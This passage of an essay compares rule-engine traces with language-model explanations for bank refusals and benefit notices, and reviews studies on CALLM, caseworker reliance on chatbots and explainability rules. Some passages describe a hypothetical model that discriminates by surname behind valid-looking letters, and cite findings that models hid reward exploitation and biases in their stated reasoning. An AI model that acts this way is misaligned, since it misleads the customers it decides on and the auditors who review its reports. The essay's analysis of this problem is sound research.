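A system that returned the right rule and two irrelevant ones would score 0.5, so even the lowest result could help a lawyer find the problem.

However, the test was easy because every faulty explanation was a flat contradiction, such as "your income is too high, so you are eligible". Real notices are more likely to omit an exception or use the wrong figure. The researchers also chose cases that depended on a single rule, and they acknowledge that their encoding leaves out discretion and many exceptions.

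The San Diego case shows that a notice can pass without identifying which income limit the county used. The county's own calculation used a limit of $1,354, while a limit of $2,082 applied to people in a special eligibility category. The man's income was above both, so the explanation was consistent with either. For someone with an income of $1,700, the choice of limit would have decided the case.

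A conflict means the explanation does not support the decision. The decision could still be right, because the county may have had a good ground that it failed to mention.

An explanation can be consistent with the facts and rules without justifying the decision. Suppose the bank writes, "We refused this payment because we have verified your identity." The identity check is a fact, the refusal is correct because of R3, and no rule contradicts the letter once the program has encoded the override clause. The solver would therefore find no conflict, even though a verified identity is an absurd reason to refuse a payment.

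A stricter check would use only the rules and the grounds stated in the letter, then add the opposite decision:

- Consistency: rules + facts + explanation + refusal can all be true together.
- Justification: rules + stated grounds + permission cannot all be true together.

If the stated ground is the verified identity, the payment could still be permitted, so the letter fails the second check. If the ground is that the payee is on the list, the payment cannot be permitted under R3, so the letter passes. The bank would also have to confirm that the stated ground is true.

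### Auditing the letter or the system

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla argue that public agencies need audits of their justifications more than explanations of their models. The notice is often the only account of the decision that applicants see, and they have to base any appeal on it. The process behind it may be hard to follow even without machine learning, because rules change often and caseworkers use their judgment. The notice has to satisfy the law however the decision was made. An agency could check a notice against the law before sending it, and a lawyer could do so afterward without obtaining the agency's software.

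The main objection is that a legally valid explanation can conceal an improper ground. Suppose the bank uses a language model to decide whether to approve large payments, and the model turns down more of them when the payee has a foreign surname. Every refused customer gets a letter saying that the payment was above $10,000 and had no approval. Each letter is true and R2 supports each refusal, so checking any single letter against the rulebook would not reveal the pattern. An auditor would have to compare approvals across customers, or rerun the same case with a different surname.

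The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The government wanted to add a citizenship question to the census and said the answers would help it enforce voting rights. The Court found that the evidence could reasonably support adding the question but that the stated reason was contrived, and it sent the matter back. It could find the reason contrived only because it had evidence of how officials had made the decision, which a solver comparing the stated reason with the statute would not have had.

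The objection matters most for discretionary decisions, such as those under R2, where an unbiased officer might have approved the payment. If R3 leaves the bank no choice, a customer who learns about the model's bias still cannot get the payment through, although the bias may break discrimination law. Checking notices can still catch those that are legally inadequate, whatever caused the decision, but a notice that passes does not rule out a fault in the system that made the decision.

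### Training a model to write better justifications

Developers can train a model to write texts that match the law, instead of checking a text after it is written. In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) trained a model called CALLM to assess statements that companies must publish under Australia's Modern Slavery Act. CALLM reads a sentence from a statement and decides whether it meets a criterion, such as describing how the company would help victims or punish offenders. It also writes a justification based on a short list of rules that experts derived from the Act.

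During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward:

Total reward = format + required tags + correct answer + judge's score

Each part is worth at most 1. The judge is another language model, which scores the justification for qualities such as accuracy, clarity, consistency and "fidelity to key rules". Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Fidelity here means that the justification covers the rules and preserves their legal meaning, not that it reflects how the trained model reached its answer.

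CALLM scored 0.639 on a 0-to-1 measure of classification accuracy. The same small model scored 0.559 when the researchers trained it without the judge. GPT-4o, a much larger but now old model, scored 0.617 when given worked examples. The judge gave CALLM's justifications an average score of 0.74, compared with 0.53 for GPT-4o's.

The second comparison is weak evidence of legal validity, because CALLM was trained to meet the same judge's criteria. In a more independent test, five volunteers compared 54 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, and chose CALLM's 200 times out of 270. But only two of the volunteers knew the field, and all five used criteria similar to the judge's. Their preference shows that CALLM's answers looked more closely tied to the rules, though a lawyer might still reject many of them.

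The judge can give a high score to a justification that relies on a link missing from the source text. In one published example, a company wrote that its compliance officers investigate violations of its code of conduct and may dismiss employees. CALLM classified this as a remedy for modern slavery, although the printed passage does not mention slavery. The answer matched the experts' label, and the judge scored the justification 0.9 and described it as clear, without noting that the model had added the link to slavery itself.

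The reward does not depend directly on how the model reached its answer. Two versions of CALLM that wrote the same text would get the same reward, even if one applied the rules and the other reacted to a word such as "remedial". This kind of training can therefore make justifications more legally valid without making them more faithful.

It might still improve faithfulness indirectly. CALLM writes its justification before its answer and gets a reward for answering correctly, so training could strengthen the link between justification and answer if working through the rules helps. The rise from 0.559 to 0.639 fits this explanation, but the judge may instead have given the model more information about which answers were right. Training may also fail to create this link. The guard model that Sadhu and colleagues trained usually cited the right policy but rarely changed its verdict when that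 policy was reversed.

Xu and colleagues did not measure faithfulness. They present the texts as material for a human reviewer, who must check each reason and make the final decision. They say that nobody should trust the texts as explanations on their own. Researchers could test whether CALLM uses the rules it cites by reversing a rule, or altering a step in the justification, and seeing whether the answer changes.

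## The case for and against relying on these explanations

A bank could rely on an explanation of the refused $14,000 payment in three ways. A compliance officer could read it as advice before deciding, or use it as a first draft of the letter to the customer. The system could also refuse the payment itself and send the explanation without anyone at the bank reading it first, which makes the explanation part of a binding decision about a person. Some arguments hold for advice but not for binding decisions, because the officer can check the explanation against the rulebook and the file, which the customer doesn't have.

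### Contesting mistakes

One argument for explanations is that they help people get bad decisions reversed:

1. People need to know the grounds of a decision to contest it.
2. The explanation states those grounds.
3. People who know the grounds can find mistakes in them and get the decision corrected.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) treat knowing the grounds for a decision as a condition of democratic government, because nobody can appeal a decision without knowing why it was made.

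The argument fails if the explanation doesn't state the real grounds for the decision. Suppose a bank refuses a payment because the payee shares a name with a person under sanctions. A customer who reads "The payee is on the list" can clear up the confusion by sending the bank the payee's date of birth. If the letter instead reads "We have not verified your identity", the customer will bring in a passport, and the bank will refuse the payment again. The argument is therefore stronger for letters built from a rule engine's trace than for a language model's account of its own verdict.

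Customers also have to understand the explanations. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that technical explanations give refused applicants nothing they can act on, and that lenders owe them a justification instead. A justification is easier to follow, but it helps with an appeal only if the lender relied on it.

This argument matters most for binding decisions. An officer who gets bad advice can ignore it without appealing to anyone.

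### Checking the cited rule

An officer who reads "R3 prohibits this payment because the payee is on the list" can open the rulebook, search the list and decide whether R3 supports the refusal. The officer can do this without trusting the system, provided the rule is clear enough to apply and the officer takes the time to look.

The check covers only whether the stated ground is legally valid. This may be enough for advice and first drafts, because the officer takes over the decision and can also read the other rules. The citation is much less useful to a customer who has never seen the rulebook.

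### Writing the rules down

The people who build a rule engine have to state every rule it applies, and in doing so they may find gaps and conflicts, such as a missing override clause, before a customer does.

But many gaps never cause a conflict, and a programmer can decide what "listed party" means without anyone else learning that the rulebook was unclear. Language models make encoding rules cheaper, but they can also fill gaps without anyone noticing. In experiments on US benefits policy, Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* found that models turned policy into code more successfully when the logic was simple, and concluded that people must review the output.

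*ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a system that makes this review harder to skip. A user describes a new rule in plain English, and a language model proposes a formal version. The user sees the exact formal statement before the system applies it. A symbolic engine then works out the consequences. The system builds the explanation from templates, so a user can still explore and edit a case when the language model is unavailable.

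Writing rules down benefits the bank while people are building the system, and would do so even if nobody read the explanations. That makes rule engines worth building, but it gives little reason to believe the explanation in any particular letter.

### A record for auditors

Auditors need a record of how a decision was made. A rule engine writes one each time it runs, but people often don't keep one. Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) argue in *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* that an official may have had good reasons for writing a regulation, but nobody can recover them from the regulation afterward and so check whether they still hold.

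The contrast is weaker for individual cases, since a bank officer who refuses a payment may well leave notes in the file. The trace would also include any mistake in the facts it started from. The trace's advantage is greatest when a system makes thousands of binding decisions, because an auditor who finds the mistyped $1,000 limit in one trace can search for every other customer it affected.

### What readers do with a wrong answer

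The main argument against fluent explanations is that they make wrong verdicts more convincing. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a paper on finding bank accounts that criminals use to move money, cites an earlier survey in which more than 90% of non-experts found model-written explanations convincing. But only an experiment that includes wrong verdicts can test the argument, because readers who find explanations of correct verdicts convincing might still notice when a verdict is wrong.

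*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for CalFresh food benefits and had four years of experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question.

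The suggestions came from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, both prompted to give reasons. For each question, experts helped pick the most helpful correct suggestion and, where one existed, the most plausible wrong one. The researchers could then set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right, and those with suggestions got 70%. The table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion to show.

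| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong suggestions led many caseworkers to give up answers they would have got right alone. The drop in accuracy on easy questions is probably somewhat exaggerated. There were only four easy questions, and the researchers classed them as easy because the unaided group did well on them, so some of that group's success may have been luck.

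The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not change significantly with its quality. As a result, they also missed questions that the chatbot got right. When every suggestion was correct, they still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

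A chatbot can therefore be useful on average and still be harmful in many individual cases. If it is right with probability a, the figures for all 35 questions give an expected accuracy of 73a + 19(1 − a) percent, which exceeds the unaided 38% once a is above about 0.35. An agency that looked only at averages would adopt a chatbot that was wrong half the time, even though some clients could lose benefits because of its wrong suggestions.

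Models still commonly give wrong answers on this subject. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well models help people with food assistance. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 77%.

Gosciak and colleagues did not show anyone an answer without reasons, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. Other studies suggest that explanations do have an effect. Arunkumar cites research in which readers relied too much on wrong explanations, and other research in which written reasons helped readers less than their accuracy would suggest. More encouragingly, when a refusal had only one ground, people whose letter simply listed the reasons got a different result as often as people whose letter told them what to change.

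The caseworkers were told not to use outside tools, so they could not look anything up. Gosciak and colleagues suggest adding word-for-word citations from policy documents, which a motivated caseworker could check. Earlier research found that citations increase readers' trust, but more trust helps only if readers also get better at rejecting wrong answers. Busy readers may not check the citations either, given that 37% of the participants failed a test of whether they were reading the questions carefully.

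These results bear most directly on advice to professionals, where a human reader is supposed to catch the errors. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment with bank compliance officers. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) comes closest and is based on interviews with 20 finance professionals. They regarded accuracy and compliance as non-negotiable, but ease of understanding determined whether a system was usable in practice. The interviews relied on what people chose to report, so they may have missed failures that nobody noticed. If banks do choose systems for ease of understanding, they may end up favoring explanations that read well over faithful ones.

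### Discretion and vague standards

A rule engine can apply R2's $10,000 limit directly. Suppose the bank replaced that limit with a rule that officers should approve large payments "consistent with the customer's normal business". A programmer would have to invent a definite condition for the engine to apply, such as no more than twice the customer's average payment. The trace would then show a precise calculation that is not in the bank's rule.

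The programmer can instead make the engine stop and refer the question to an officer. The trace would then record "Officer judged the payment inconsistent with normal business", which is accurate but explains little unless the officer adds a reason. So the objection limits how much of a decision a rule engine's trace can explain, but it does not rule out using rule engines.

Someone still has to decide which conditions need an officer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether language models can do this by having them classify which criteria a fixed procedure could check. On clear examples, the models agreed almost perfectly, with scores of 0.92 to 0.99 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. On criteria taken from regulations, the scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, and the models disagreed about 61% of the criteria. Some models tended to classify too many criteria as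 checkable by a fixed procedure and others too few, and a model's tendency could reverse from one set of texts to another. Adding a cautious model as a safeguard would therefore not work, because no model was cautious on every set of texts.

An engine that only gives advice can leave the vague part of a rule to the officer with little loss. But when the engine makes a binding decision with no officer involved, the condition invented to replace the vague part becomes the bank's actual rule, and the customer may never find out that it differs from the rulebook.

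### Reasons written to fit the answer

In the tests on language models, explanations often left out factors that had more influence on the verdict than the ones included, so a reader should not assume that an explanation shows what caused the verdict.

The reasons a model gives can be useful even if they don't reflect how it reached its decision. Mayne and colleagues found that they helped observers predict what a model would do in similar cases. An officer who reads "R3 prohibits this payment" as advice can also judge the argument on its merits, just as a judge can accept a good argument from a lawyer who was paid to make it. The objection to relying on these reasons is far stronger when a decision is binding and the law entitles people to know the real grounds for it.

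Hofweber and colleagues apply the objection to the making of regulations, such as how much pollution to allow. Their argument against giving this task to a single model goes as follows:

1. Citizens should be able to learn why a regulation was adopted.
2. If a model gives reasons for its recommendation, it is unclear whether they determined the recommendation or came afterward.
3. The model is also closed to public inspection and may be biased.
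4. A single model would therefore be "even more inscrutable than a human regulator".

The comparison with a human regulator is the doubtful step. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that regulators' reasons are often lost and that lobbying may influence regulators out of public view, and they offer no experiment comparing regulators with models. Researchers can rerun a model without one group's submission and see whether the recommendation changes. They cannot do this with an official who has already read the submission. But if only the company that owns the model can run such tests, the public is no better off, and the conclusion becomes much more plausible.

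One proposed system has a separate model for each group of stakeholders and an explicit method for combining the groups' preferences. Suppose a region must choose between putting several power plants in one neighborhood and spreading them over three, each with 100 residents. In a simple vote, the 200 people outside the chosen neighborhood would outvote the 100 inside it. If the method counted each resident of the chosen neighborhood three times because the plants would harm them more, those residents would win by 300 to 200. A citizen could see which method the system used and argue for another.

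That makes the combining step easy to explain, but each stakeholder model could still misrepresent its group. If a language model wrongly recorded that residents did not mind the noise, the final calculation would be clear but would rest on a mistake about what residents want. The system Hofweber and colleagues propose, which nobody has built yet, would let stakeholders check their input and leave the final decision to a human regulator.

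The argument concerns writing rules, whereas a bank applies existing ones. It carries over to the officer's discretion under R2, which requires weighing one consideration against another, but it has little force against an engine applying R3.

### Can current methods satisfy financial regulators?

Guo, Wu and Yiu argue more broadly in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that current methods for explaining language models cannot meet regulators' requirements, and that compliance has become "theater". They compare what these methods can do with the requirements of six regulatory frameworks, including the EU AI Act and those of financial authorities in the United States, Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong. Their argument holds only if every available method falls short of those requirements.

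SHAP gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction by measuring how the prediction changes when that input is added to every possible combination of the others. With F inputs, there are 2^F combinations. Guo and colleagues point out that testing them all is impossible if every token is an input. A prompt of 300 tokens has about 10^90 combinations.

But an auditor who wants to know about the amount, the approval, the payee and the identity check has only 16 combinations of four inputs to test. For larger files, the auditor can estimate the shares from a sample. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) includes an efficient version of SHAP for language models that classify financial data, and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses SHAP to check models' own explanations. So only exact calculation over tokens is impossible, and few auditors need it. Still, a practical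 calculation could show that the payee's listing mattered without showing that the model had applied R3.

LIME, another method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. Guo and colleagues object that LIME's ranking of factors can change when someone reruns it on the same case. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) adds that both LIME and SHAP depend on assumptions about whether factors vary independently. A payment's amount and an officer's approval, for example, do not vary independently, because officers see only large payments.

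The evidence on chains of thought is striking but old. Guo and colleagues report that only 1 of 426 biased outputs acknowledged the biasing feature, and that models which had learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These figures match the results of Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and of Chen, Benton and colleagues in 2025. They cannot show the rate for current models or for ordinary compliance questions.

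The argument also depends on what regulators require. If a bank only has to tell people how different data would have changed the result, it can find out by rerunning the case with that data, without SHAP, LIME or a chain of thought.

Finally, a bank can let a rule engine decide and a language model write the letter. Guo and colleagues list such hybrid designs among six counterarguments they examine. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) supports a similar division of labor in credit risk. It finds that language models are better at putting another method's factor rankings into words than at replacing that method. "Cannot" is therefore too strong for financial AI as a whole, but it is fair for a bank that lets a language model refuse customers and copies the model's stated reasons into binding letters.

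Guo and colleagues also mention that 72% of UK financial firms use AI and that US consumers owe more than $5 trillion. Neither figure measures how many decisions about customers language models make, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Human officials do it too

One reply to all these objections is that people also give reasons that did not drive their decisions. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the version by Zerilli and colleagues like this, before rejecting it:

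1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the concern is mistaken.

The classic evidence about people comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

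Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. After the experimenter casually set one cord swinging, people typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third credited this hint. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, and all of them credited that one.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their behavior by working out what would plausibly have caused it. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An officer who refuses a payment because the payee is on the list will probably report that correctly. But an officer who withholds approval under R2 because of a bad first impression of the customer may sincerely cite the amount instead.

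*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argues that cues about what the researchers expected could account for the results. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they thought people would be wrong, but add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The studies show that people can be badly wrong about their reasons, but not how often officials are.

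Zerilli and colleagues object to demands that AI systems reveal their inner workings when judges and officials only have to give the kind of reasons people use in everyday decisions. They do not oppose a right to explanation, but they worry that holding AI to a stricter standard would keep accurate systems out of use. Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments suggesting that people do demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision makers.

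Even if people are as opaque as machines, the demand on machines may still be justified, because we may ask too little of people. Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* favors AI in some legal decisions, but points out that the human habit of inventing justifications afterward is a major reason the law requires decisions to be explained and reviewable. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a higher standard for algorithms than for people in some situations.

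Scale is one difference between officers and software that affects what a bank should demand. If a single model writes 10,000 refusal letters and 5% of them mislead, 500 customers get a misleading letter. A hundred officers might mislead as many customers, but their mistakes would vary, and a colleague could notice that one officer's letters were odd. With a single model, though, the bank can fix all later letters by correcting the model.

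Rule engines and language models also differ in repeatability. A rule engine gives the same verdict and trace each time it gets the same facts and rules. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different verdicts and explanations for identical inputs, and that removing a comma can change its output. A bank that reran the model during an appeal might get a different explanation, so it has to store the original and test the model over many runs.

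Software's clearest advantage over a human officer is that it is easier to test. An auditor can give a model the same payment a hundred times with the payee's surname changed and count the refusals. This would not work on an officer, who would remember the case. Auditors can compare decisions on similar files across many officers, but that reveals a pattern across the group more readily than the cause of one decision. Since banks can run these tests on software cheaply, it is reasonable to demand them, even though nobody could demand the same of an officer. Customers cannot run the tests themselves, so the bank or its regulator has to.

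### Stricter demands for binding decisions

Hammer (2024), in *Navigating the Neural Network*, proposes that financial regulators classify AI systems by their potential impact and risk, and set explanation requirements accordingly. In the payment case, a model that gives advice could meet a modest requirement, such as citing rules the officer can check. The caseworker experiment suggests that the bank should also protect the officer's judgment, for example by having the officer record a verdict before seeing the model's, so that a disagreement prompts a second look. Gosciak and colleagues did not test this procedure, but their unaided caseworkers did far better than those who saw a wrong suggestion.

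A first draft also carries the risk that an officer may edit the wording without reconsidering the grounds. The bank could leave the grounds blank and have the officer fill them in from the rulebook. If no officer reviews a binding refusal, the bank has to find any errors before sending the letter, because the customer will be the next person to read it. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible for a benefit at all.
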